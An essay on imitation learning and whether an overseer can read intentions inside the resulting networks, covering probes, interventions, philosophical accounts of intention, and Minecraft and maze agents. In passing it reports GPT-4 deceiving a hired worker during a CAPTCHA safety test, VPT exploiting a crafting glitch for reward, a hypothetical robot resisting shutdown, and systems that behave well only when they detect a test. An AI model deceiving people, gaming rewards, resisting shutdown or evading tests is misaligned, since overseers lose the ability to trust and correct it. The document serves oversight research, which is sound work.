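# Whether AI trained by imitation has intentions that overseers can read

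## How imitation training works and how researchers look inside the result

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of someone else acting. The demonstrator can be a human driver, a chess player, a technician guiding a robot arm, or another program. Language models also learn this way, from an enormous number of pages of text, each of which records a person choosing one word after another. Engineers like the method because it lets them train a self-driving car, for example, without having to define good driving or let the car crash repeatedly as it learns by trial and error.

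A human driver who brakes at a crossing usually intends to avoid hitting somebody. A system trained to imitate the driver also brakes there, which raises the question of whether anything inside it plays the same role as the driver's intention. Answering that requires a careful definition of intention. If a state inside the system directs its behaviour, and the people responsible for the system can read that state, they may get a warning before the behaviour happens.

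### Copying actions

The training data is a long list of pairs. Each pair holds a situation, s, and the action, a, that the demonstrator took in it. The situation might be a camera image or a chess position. The system in training, which researchers call a policy and write as π, takes in a situation and puts out a probability for every available action, so π(a|s) is the probability it gives to action a in situation s. The simplest kind of imitation training, behaviour cloning, adjusts the numbers inside the network until the recorded actions become more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on scheduling problems, gives it in the usual form:

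L = −E[log π(a|s)]

The E stands for an average over all the recorded pairs. Suppose the human braked at the crossing. A network that gave braking a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total being averaged, one that gave it 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 adds about 4.6. The penalty is largest when the network is confidently wrong. The average is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often the demonstrators took each action. If drivers in some situation brake seven times in ten, the best possible copy gives braking a probability of 0.7.

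In its first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate writers in the same way that a cloned driver learns to imitate a human driver. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), which is added to the end of the text to form the next situation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, with the same sum of logarithms over recorded steps. Language models also share a familiar weakness of cloning. A cloned driver that drifts a little reaches a position the human never visited, and then drifts further. A language model's small errors can accumulate in the same way once its own output becomes its input.

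The formula contains only the situation, the recorded action and a probability, so it has no term for why the demonstrator braked or how the network arrived at its 0.9. Two networks that give the same probabilities on the recorded situations get the same loss, whatever goes on inside them. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn where the cup is by looking at the bowl. It will still grasp the cup correctly in every training case, so the loss does not distinguish it from a robot that looks at the cup. Only a scene with the bowl moved would reveal the difference, and the recordings contain no such scene.

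### The driver and the brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two networks of identical design learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives images that show the dashboard and the view through the windshield. Network B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver presses the brake. In the recordings, this light predicts braking extremely well, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. A therefore learns to brake when the light is on, while B has to learn to brake when a pedestrian is in view. Both reach a low loss. On the road, though, the light comes on only when A itself brakes, so while the light is off, A has no cue to start braking.

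That car is a hypothetical example, but de Haan and colleagues ran simulated control problems with the same structure: a toy car that has to get up a hill, a one-legged hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each problem, they trained two policies of the same design on the same demonstrations. One saw only the ordinary observation, while the other also saw the demonstrator's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both policies predicted unseen demonstrations almost perfectly, but the one that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other or never managed it. In Pong, it scored lower in the game even though it had a lower loss on unseen demonstrations.

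De Haan and colleagues also reprinted figures from an earlier driving study set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that could see the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that couldn't, but it drove worse, with 6.49 ± 5.72 collisions compared with about 3.4. Because the spread is so wide, these figures are weak evidence on their own, and the argument rests on the paper's own game experiments.

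De Haan and colleagues addressed this problem using information from outside the recordings. They trained a single network that could run with any subset of its inputs switched off, tried it with different subsets, and kept the one that earned the most reward. On the hill car and the hopping robot, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. In a second version of the method, they asked a live expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions.

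*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that the word "causal" is a mistake here. The learner in those experiments could see every relevant variable, so there was no hidden common cause, and plain behaviour cloning would have found the right policy with unlimited data covering every situation. The paper attributes the problem to feedback, in which one mistaken brake soon becomes evidence for more braking and the car ends up in situations the demonstrator never recorded. In the worst case, a policy with error rate ε per step can accumulate a total error of order T²ε over T steps, while a policy corrected by an expert during training stays near Tε. At a one per cent error rate over a hundred steps, the bound rises from about one expected mistake with expert correction to as many as one at every step without it.

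The dispute matters a good deal for choosing a remedy but less for understanding what happens inside the network, since Spencer and colleagues agree that the learner "often comes to rely on" features that predict decisions well in the recordings but not outside them. No robot fleet has met the condition of having unlimited data that covers every situation.

Later work found the same pattern in more realistic settings. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies on expert driving in a realistic city simulator and found what they call the inertia problem. A stopped car in the recordings nearly always stays stopped, so the trained policy stops at a red light and then has trouble starting again. With robots, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, created a misleading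 correlation on purpose. They fine-tuned a policy on two batches of real demonstrations, one pairing camera position A with instruction C and the other pairing position B with instruction D. When they then gave it instruction D from position A, it carried out C. Throughout training, the camera position had been enough to predict the right action without the instruction.

Xing and colleagues also worked out how strong such a false link can be. They considered two batches of data that share no camera positions and no tasks, with camera and task varying independently within each batch. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between camera and task across the whole collection then has strength 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variation in cameras and tasks within the batches. With no variety inside the batches, C is zero and the link is perfect. Variety inside each batch weakens the link, and so does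 overlap between batches. The robot collection they examined holds over a million recorded episodes, but it consists of many separate batches with fairly little variety in each, which is close to the worst arrangement.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) argues that more data helps only when it adds the relevant variation, and an experiment by Liu, Sima and colleagues in *PerturBot* (2026) supports this. Their robot learned to pick up objects by imitating successful demonstrations, in which the gripper always closed and then lifted. The robot lifted in 94% of trials when its gripper had closed on an object, but also in 82% when it had closed on nothing. Doubling the number of demonstrations reduced the second figure only to 80%. Adding random movements and failed attempts with accurate labels, along with altered camera views and more detailed instructions, reduced it to 24%, while the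 robot still lifted in 92% of trials when it held an object.

The problem can be fixed with effort, but Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed the record in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* and concluded that each instance has needed its own fix and that no low-effort fix has carried over to another instance. In one example from driving research, according to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a policy can get competitive scores from the car's own status and its navigation instructions alone, without any view of the road.

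### Where imitation stops

Today's chatbots and agents are trained first by imitation and then partly by other methods. The first stage, pre-training, teaches a network to predict the next token, so that it continues text the way its writers might have. Developers then apply post-training. Some of this is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples chosen to show the behaviour developers want. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts both pre-training and supervised fine-tuning as imitation for that reason. The rest of post-training is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) bases its model of how developers build such systems on a version in which the score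 comes from a function fitted to human judgements.

A cloning loss measures how closely a network matches what a demonstrator did. Reinforcement learning can instead score results, such as whether a program passes its tests, so it can strengthen any internal machinery that gets results, including machinery that served no purpose in copying. A commercial chatbot of 2026 is trained in both ways, and a goal-like state inside it might come from either stage or from both. Findings about such a chatbot don't automatically apply to a network trained only to copy chess moves, or vice versa, so any claim about a particular system has to start with how it was trained.

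### Instruments for looking inside

One way to avoid opaque networks is to build the imitator out of readable parts. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) does this for doctors diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. Its model has an explicit belief about the patient's condition, which each test result updates, and explicit boundaries between beliefs that lead to different actions, so one can look up why it ordered a follow-up test. But somebody has to choose the short list of possible conditions in advance, and it is hard to see what the corresponding list would be for a chatbot.

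For ordinary networks, researchers work with activations, the numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a small image network that counts black shapes on a white grid. The network divides each picture into patches and holds 768 numbers for every patch at each of its twelve layers. A different picture changes all these numbers but not the network itself.

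A probe is a small separate model, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict some fact from a network's activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes a typical case, which starts with a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers freeze the network, run sentences through it, and train a probe to predict the tense of the main verb from the activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense. Probes have recovered many kinds of information from language models, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) mentions grammatical structure, facts about the world and whether a statement is true.

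Steering means changing a network's activations while it runs. One simple method is to average a language model's activations over cheerful texts, subtract their average over gloomy texts, and add the difference while the model writes something new. If the new text is more cheerful than it would otherwise have been, those activations affect tone. A related method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. Huang and Chang took the activations for one shape in a two-shape picture, pasted them into the run on a one-shape picture, and checked whether the count changed.

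Sparse autoencoders deal with a nuisance, which is that a single number in a network rarely stands for a single thing. The autoencoder is a second network, and it learns to rewrite each set of activations h as a sum of features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. There may be many thousands of features, but training keeps nearly all the f's at zero for any one input. People then look at what switches a feature on and give it a name. If a feature comes on for "Monday", "Thursday" and "Sunday", they might label it "days of the week". These labels are guesses, and the features themselves can be flawed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, covers features that never switch on, duplicates, and features that change when the same training starts from another random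 seed.

### Readable and used

Network A brakes for the dashboard light, but the pedestrian is also in its camera image. A's activations may well carry a trace of the pedestrian, and a probe could learn to find it. An engineer watching that probe would see "pedestrian ahead" come up just before the recorded stops and might conclude that A brakes for pedestrians. That conclusion would be wrong even though the probe had detected the pedestrian correctly, because A is responding to the light.

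A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, because training puts little pressure on the network to discard it. Much of the input survives through the layers whether or not the output depends on it, and the network may also keep details that tend to accompany useful information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* describes a controlled test in which networks incidentally encoded information even when it was random noise. The probe can also introduce errors because it is itself a trained model, and a powerful one can work out an answer that the network never computed. Researchers usually prefer probes that compute only a weighted sum because of this risk, which the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses.

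Huang and Chang's counting network clearly shows the gap between what a probe can read and what a network uses. In the last layers, a probe on the patches that contain shapes reads the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from a picture with a different total doesn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe does poorly on the same patches, yet swapping the activations changes the answer from one to two, or from two to one. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the last layers the network has already gathered the count into a separate summary position, which it uses to answer, and that the information in the patches is left over. The network is tiny, the task is artificial, and the patching experiments used only 20 pairs of pictures. But if what a probe can read differs from what the network uses here, nobody should assume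 that the two match in a large model.

In language models too, the information a probe can read is not necessarily what drives behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a probe that separates true statements from false ones, breaks it down into sparse-autoencoder features, and switches features off to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The features that best matched the probe's direction were mostly poor candidates for changing behaviour. Selecting features by how active they were as well as how closely they matched flipped the behaviour nearly three times as often as selecting by match alone, but still only 17.6% of the time.

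An intervention is better evidence than a probe for the same reason that a drug trial is better evidence than a survey of people who happen to take the drug. A probe shows that some activations correlate with some fact. When a researcher sets the activations by hand and leaves the input alone, any change in behaviour must come from the activations. In network A, deleting the trace of the light would stop the braking, but deleting the trace of the pedestrian would not.

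Interventions can mislead too. If researchers push the activations hard enough, the network ends up in a condition that no real input would produce, and a change in behaviour may only mean that something broke. *Decodability is Not Causality* therefore checks that the model still produces coherent output. Huang and Chang add that patching can show that a set of activations matters without showing what information it carries. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends reading a state first and then steering it, as a stricter test than either method alone.

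A probe that detects a trace the network doesn't use may still be useful to an overseer, because it can give correct warnings as long as the trace and the behaviour occur together. Network A similarly did well in training by relying on a correlation that held there.

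## What would make an internal state an intention

Even if the trace of the pedestrian in network A did drive its braking, it wouldn't be an intention. A state that tracks whether somebody is in the road works more like a belief, whereas an intention would be about what the car is going to do and would help bring it about. Most research on the inner states of language models has looked for something like beliefs or knowledge. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, considers intentions instead in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, which lists five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions and compares two kinds of internal state with them.

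### Five marks of an intention

Much of the list comes from Michael Bratman, a philosopher who has written about how plans organise what people do. Williams explains it with everyday examples in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*

An intention has to make the world fit it, which Williams calls directive function. Someone who intends to put beer in the fridge should go and get some on finding the fridge empty. Someone who believes there is already beer in the fridge should instead drop the belief, because a belief has to fit the world. Most of the other marks of an intention presuppose directive function.

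Intentions also vary in how far into the future they reach and in how abstract they are. A person can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years. A dancer may intend one exact movement, while someone who intends to get a well-paid job has left open which job, when, and how to get it.

Unlike a desire, an intention involves commitment. A person can want both to eat chocolate cake and to lose weight for years, but forming an intention to eat the cake settles whether to eat it. For this reason, a person's intentions should be consistent with one another. Someone shouldn't intend both to have lunch with a friend and to be on a plane at the time. Intentions also tend to last, since people don't usually reconsider a decision without a reason.

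The last mark of an intention is that it shapes further planning before anyone acts on it. Someone who intends to go on holiday next summer still has to choose a place and buy tickets, and the intention rules out other plans for the same weeks.

Williams compares these marks with function vectors, which set a language model to a task such as giving opposites, and with output features, which make a particular word more likely, such as the rhyme at the end of a line. The results are mixed. Both kinds of state do well on abstraction. Both also relate to text further ahead, though not far. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) notes that the evidence covers content at least ten tokens away, but ten tokens is often less than a sentence. The case for planning is fairly good for output features, because a word the model has yet to write can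 shape the words leading up to it. The case for commitment is weakest, because several candidate words are active at once, all of them influence the line, and repeated runs can end on different ones.

Whether a state has a directive function depends on what "function" means. In a thin sense, a state has this function if switching it on produces the behaviour, and both kinds of state meet that condition. Philosophers also use the word in a richer sense that depends on history. The heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is the reason animals have hearts. In pre-training, a language model only predicts words that somebody else has already written, so a state that promotes "rabbit" may have survived training because it predicted the word well, with its power to produce the word as a by-product. Williams suggests that some language models may have directive states in the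 rich sense and others only in the thin one, depending on whether their training included generating text.

The same doubt applies to every policy trained by imitation. In a network trained to copy human chess moves, the activations that predict a human's next move also produce the network's own move when it plays. Reinforcement learning is different because the score depends on the system's own actions.

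Williams doubts that the question "do language models have intentions?" has a clear yes-or-no answer, and a looser term is more useful for oversight. An intention-like state is an internal state that directs behaviour towards an outcome and has some or all of the other marks of intention. A tool that alerted overseers to such states would be worth having even if philosophers never agreed on whether to call them intentions.

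### Intention as a reason for acting

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, ask which of an action's effects gave the agent its reason for acting. On their account, the agent intended an effect if some other action it could have taken would have been at least as good as the one it chose, had that other action also produced the effect.

A hypothetical courier robot can take one of two routes. Route A delivers a parcel, which is worth 10, and uses time and fuel worth 3. Route B delivers nothing and uses time and fuel worth 1. Route A is also noisy, but the noise has no value to the robot, positive or negative. The robot takes route A.

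| | Value of route A | Value of route B |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Route B also delivers the parcel | 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Route B also makes the noise | 7 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

If the parcel would arrive on route B as well, the robot would switch, since 9 beats 7. Delivery was therefore its reason for taking route A, and it intended the delivery. Adding the noise to route B changes nothing, so the noise was a side effect. In the general definition, π is what the agent did, π′ is an alternative and Y is the set of effects in question:

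expected value of π ≤ expected value of π′ when Y turns out as it would have under π

For delivery this gives 7 ≤ 9, which is true. For noise it gives 7 ≤ −1, which is false.

The simple test can fail when an agent has several reasons at once. Suppose route A also delivers a letter worth 4, raising the route's value to 11. Guaranteeing only the parcel on route B gives 9, and guaranteeing only the letter gives 3, so neither is enough to make the robot switch. Guaranteeing both gives 13, which is enough. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of effects that, when guaranteed, makes the alternative at least as good, and they count everything in that set as intended. The noise does not count as intended, because the parcel and the letter are enough without it.

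The definition counts the steps towards a goal as intended. In one of the paper's examples, a robot that has to fetch coffee must acquire beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes, and it intends all three. The definition leaves out harm that the agent foresaw but had no use for, so an overseer who watched only for intended harm would miss it. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway.

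The calculation must use the agent's own values and its own beliefs about what causes what. Ward and colleagues borrow a philosopher's example to show why. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

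Nobody can look up a neural network's values and beliefs, so the paper also gives a behavioural version, in which an experimenter fixes the effect in the world and sees whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if three conditions hold. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it picks the best available policy however the experimenter alters its situation. It must also change its policy only when the change brings a strict gain, and the experimenter must have the same causal picture as the agent.

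They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to get emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help, which seems right. The test worked less well in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of this result is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence changed more than the outcome. It may have revealed what the instructions were for, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. It is hard to change one outcome in a conversation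 without changing anything else.

The assumption of optimality is harder to defend for AI trained by imitation. A courier robot might learn from recordings in which couriers always carried a parcel to the door. If the parcel is already at the door, the robot may still set off along route A, because no recording showed a courier staying at home. The robot then fails the behavioural test for an intention to deliver. That result may be correct, but the robot would behave the same way if it had an internal state that represented delivery and drove the whole trip, but could not recognise that the job was done.

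The definition also identifies an outcome, not a state. Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from intentions for the future and from intentional mental states. An agent could meet their definition without containing any single state that an overseer could find and watch. Williams's marks describe what such a state would be like.

### Representing and intending

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, split the question into whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are confident about representation. Their leading example is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe on its activations classified each square as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. In another experiment, researchers left out of the training data every game that began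 with one of the four possible first moves, and the trained model handled those games just as well as the others.

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that models have dispositions to act suggestive but inconclusive. For them, the crucial issue is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that pursuing goals is the best explanation of them. The Othello model shows why having internal representations is different from having dispositions to act, since a network can keep track of every piece on the board without trying to win.

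Theories of mind differ on how much a system's internal states matter. For interpretationists, among them the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has desires and beliefs if they best explain its behaviour, whatever its internal states are like. Representationalists also require internal states that represent what the system wants and believes and that cause its behaviour. Overseers have a practical reason to care about the second kind of theory, since they might be able to read an internal state before the system acts, but can explain its behaviour only afterwards.

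Sceptics answer that it is wrong to attribute goals to a system that only predicts text. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) summarises the objection, often called "stochastic parrots", that such a model has no access to the intentions of the people who wrote its training data and produces words without intending anything. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that training on prediction doesn't fix what a network learns in order to predict. For example, a network that has to continue a physics textbook would do better with some grasp of physics. This is a good reply, but it supports the claim that models have representations. Showing that they have intentions requires evidence that they form goals or plans, and *Meaning without reference* offered only the judgement that some implicit planning was probable.

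*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, discusses an early piece of evidence from safety tests of GPT-4. Testers gave the model a goal that required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and it could hire a human online to help. In reasoning that the testers had prompted it to write, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and it then deceived the worker. Millière and Buckner see a limited analogue of an intention here, a sub-goal that arose in context from a goal that people had supplied. They also call the case an anecdote about a system that outsiders couldn't examine.

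The dispute looks wider than it is because "intentionality" is easily confused with "intention". Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, and a map is about something as much as a plan is. A language model's sentences might be about Paris without the model meaning to say anything about Paris. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point against one attempt to credit language models with intentionality, and concludes that there is no strong evidence for the kinds of agency that people attribute to them.

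### A log of thoughts, and its critics

If language models do have states like these, it would be useful to list them, as David Chalmers proposes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A propositional attitude is a stance towards something that could be true or false, such as believing, hoping or intending that a parcel will arrive. Chalmers's "thought logging" system would use facts about an AI system's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, to produce a running list of its attitudes. Ideally, the log would also include the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism that produced it. He grants that this is a demanding research programme and that nobody has more than a piecemeal version for humans.

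A probe might find that a courier robot's activations contain "parcel at the door", but a log also needs to record whether the robot registers that the parcel is there, predicts that it will be, or is working to get it there. Probes usually don't provide this information. The three states have the same content but call for very different responses from the person reading the log.

Friedman and Duede think that internal methods are too fragile to make such distinctions on their own. Their evidence comes mostly from the search for beliefs. One probe trained on affirmative sentences seemed to separate true statements from false ones, but it failed on sentences containing "not". Later probes overcame many such problems, but distinguishing belief from acceptance remains a harder one. A barrister may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial without believing it. Belief and acceptance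 both guide what a person says, and both can appear across many topics, so telling them apart requires changing the evidence or the stakes and seeing what the person does. Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes are fine-grained enough to tell them apart in a model.

They would start from behaviour instead, and vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools, and the length of the preceding conversation. They cite experiments in which language models gave their views on topics such as banning single-use plastics, then chose between single-use and reusable utensils. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had read or argued about the subject. The experimenters learned something useful about deployment without using a probe.

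Friedman and Duede want tests that meet the philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard of severity, under which a hypothesis passes only if it would almost certainly have failed had it been false. Behavioural tests have trouble meeting that standard in the case that worries overseers most, where a system behaves well whenever it detects a test and so passes every test it detects. Friedman and Duede acknowledge the problem of strategic behaviour, and they don't want to abandon internal methods. They argue persuasively that anyone who reads a state from activations should check the reading against behaviour in varied conditions, but their argument gives no reason to rely on behaviour alone.

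### Whether there is a fact about the goal

A more radical objection is that there may be no definite goal to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with a mouse in a maze that heads for some cheese. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, cheese now rather than tomorrow, or relief from hunger. Each description fits the same run through the maze, and one can always add another detail. Some goals also lie partly outside the agent. The mouse may be searching for something yellow, and only an observer who knows about cheese can say that its goal is cheese.

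They argue that looking inside a network doesn't help much, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is limited evidence against looking inside, because the experiment used the fixed weights of many separately trained networks, whereas the probes in most oversight research read the activations of one network as it runs. A probe that fails to transfer between networks may still work on the network it was built for.

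The problem of detail is real, but an overseer rarely needs a complete description of a goal. The overseer only needs to distinguish between candidate goals that would lead to different behaviour in situations that matter. To find out whether the courier robot's goal is delivery or delivery before noon, an overseer can guarantee delivery at three o'clock on route B and see whether the robot switches to it. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful tools if people state the assumptions behind them.

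Recordings from the brains of mice suggest that the animals track their progress through a familiar kind of task and need not represent the goal itself to reach it. If artificial neural networks sometimes work this way, a monitor that looks for a representation of the final outcome could find nothing in a system that reliably brings that outcome about.

### Sampling and choosing

When a language model writes, a simple program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Some critics deny that this amounts to choosing, on the grounds that a person who intends to say one thing doesn't pick at random among the alternatives.

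The program can choose the most probable token every time, which removes the randomness without changing the network. If the network had no intention-like state under random sampling, it doesn't gain one when somebody changes that setting, so randomness can't be the whole objection. Williams's argument about commitment is more fundamental because it concerns what happens before a token is chosen, when rival candidates are active together and all affect the output.

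Friedman and Duede reply that people do something similar. A sensible planner keeps a Plan B available, and doing so affects how they carry out Plan A, as when a traveller pays extra for a changeable ticket. The influence of a runner-up therefore proves neither a lack of commitment nor the existence of a plan with a fallback. Friedman and Duede offer the comparison to show how little one can conclude from the candidate states in isolation.

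Imitation training gives a reason to expect that a network will commit only weakly to an action before taking it. Each driver in the recordings settled on one action, but where drivers differed, the network that imitates them best gives each action a probability that matches how often drivers chose it. A network that settled on braking in advance would have a higher loss, unless the situation showed which kind of driver it was copying. After the network acts, its action becomes part of the situation, and it can then behave consistently by continuing from that record. A language model that has written "I'll take the train" is likely to keep writing about the train. From the outside, this looks like sticking to a decision, even if no internal state has lasted from one word to the next.

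### Four questions for every case

Some of these disagreements may never be resolved, but experiments can still make progress on particular systems. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. Four questions serve the same purpose here, whether the system plays chess, moves a robot arm or writes text.

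1. Can the state be read? Somebody has to be able to recover from the activations what the system is heading for, and preferably before its behaviour makes that obvious. The reading should also beat a guess from the input alone. A probe that predicts a left turn in a corridor with only a left turn has revealed nothing about the robot.

2. Does it drive behaviour? Changing the state should change the behaviour in the way that the reading predicts. The courier example offers a complementary check from outside: supply the outcome by other means and see whether the system stops working for it.

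3. Does it last and carry over to new situations? This takes in Williams's marks of reach, commitment and planning. It also guards against a state that matches the goal only in familiar surroundings, as the dashboard light matched the need to brake.

4. Would a clean reading show that no such state is there? A monitor can be right nearly every time it raises an alarm and still miss a great deal. Suppose that 100 systems in 1,000 have a hidden goal, and that a monitor catches 60 of them while raising false alarms on 45 of the other 900. It then gives a clean reading for 895 systems, and 40 of those have the hidden goal. A clean reading has lowered the risk from 10% to about 4.5%. Even that calculation depends on knowing that the monitor catches 60 in 100, which researchers can measure only on systems where they already know that the goal is there.

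## Two game-playing agents drawn to the wrong object

VPT (Video PreTraining) is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-OSS-20B is an OpenAI language model that researchers had navigate small mazes. Both usually do what people trained or told them to do, but both are also drawn to objects that are no use to them. VPT punches a villager who stands under leaves, and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes collects a key when there is no door to unlock. Such mistakes help show what an agent is after, because one that only ever chops trees might be after wood, tree trunks, or anything brown with something green above it.

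### Cloning first, then points

A Minecraft player starts with nothing in a world made of blocks. The player chops trees for logs, turns the logs into planks and sticks, and uses these to make a wooden pickaxe, which can dig the stone for a better one. The chain continues through iron to diamond. OpenAI wanted an agent that could make a diamond pickaxe using the screen, mouse and keyboard, a task that usually takes a proficient human over 20 minutes.

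Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, began with behaviour cloning. Online videos show the game but not the player's key presses, so they paid people to play while software recorded their keys, and trained a separate network to infer the keys from video frames before and after each action. This network got 90.6% of key presses right. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained VPT to predict each labelled action without seeing later frames. They considered this harder than labelling, because the cloned network "must learn to infer intent" from what the player has done so far. They did not test whether VPT does so.

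The resulting agent played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour compared with 5.44 for the paid humans. After a second round of cloning, on clips from the opening minutes of games, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but gained no new skills.

Reinforcement learning came last. Over about 1.4 million ten-minute games, VPT earned points for the items it obtained: 1/8 for each of the first eight logs, 1 for a wooden pickaxe, 4 for an iron one, 8/3 for every diamond and 8 for every diamond pickaxe. A penalty kept it close to the cloned version:

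penalty = ρ × KL(cloned policy, new policy)

KL grows as the two policies' action probabilities move apart. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% a round, reaching about 0.03 after roughly 4,000 rounds. Without the penalty, VPT never got past logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. A network that started from random settings never learned to collect logs reliably. With all three stages, VPT made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

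The finished VPT is therefore not a pure imitator, and it is hard to tell whether any goal-like state inside it comes from the videos, the points or both. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) reports that when OpenAI's researchers skipped the second round of cloning, VPT learned to exploit a glitch. It clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the menu early. The item then appeared in its inventory, and VPT collected the points even though the item was unusable. The version that had also copied early-game clips did not do this, although it earned points by the same rules. The researchers suspected that it had a stronger habit of crafting properly.

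### Six seconds of memory

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, examined the finished agent, starting with its memory. VPT takes between 3 and 10 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe when it succeeds, but it can look back over only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds at 20 frames a second. It therefore needs some other way to track which part of the job it has reached.

VPT has 64 attention heads, which draw information from earlier frames. At each moment, every head gives each frame in memory a weight that determines how much information it takes from that frame. Jucys and colleagues plotted these weights over the first 1,000 frames of a game. Some heads always attended to the last three or four frames. Others kept returning to particular earlier frames for as long as these stayed in memory, such as one in which a block of dirt had just broken or one with a message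 that the player had made a stone pickaxe. The researchers suggest that the recent frames track the immediate action, while the earlier ones show which stage of the job VPT is at. They call this speculative, and a large attention weight does not show that the frame changes what VPT does.

Much of the information VPT needs is also on the screen. A row of icons shows what the player is carrying, and a player with a stone pickaxe but no iron one should look for iron. VPT can't rely on these icons alone, because it copes well when items sit in unusual slots, including slots visible only when the inventory is open. When the researchers wiped its memory before every frame, it barely managed to reach a tree, chopped a single log and never crafted anything.

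They also replaced 128 consecutive frames with solid red while VPT was at a tree, which filled its whole memory with red. Once the normal picture returned, the probability of attacking the tree rose back to nearly 100% within a few frames, while the probabilities for moving the camera took much longer to recover. VPT had apparently resumed the task of chopping just from seeing the tree.

This bears on whether VPT stores a goal. Its weights are fixed after training and make it tend to go from logs to planks to pickaxes in every game. In that sense the goal is permanent, but an overseer could not watch it form or change during a game. A stored intention would be a pattern in the activations that represented "make a diamond pickaxe" and lasted through the game. Traces of old frames can last longer than the 6.4 seconds, but in the one test of this, they changed action probabilities by only about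 0.1%. More likely, VPT repeatedly works out what to do next from the scene and the last few seconds. Jucys and colleagues compare it to Clive Wearing, a musician whose amnesia left him with about seven seconds of memory but who could still play long piano pieces.

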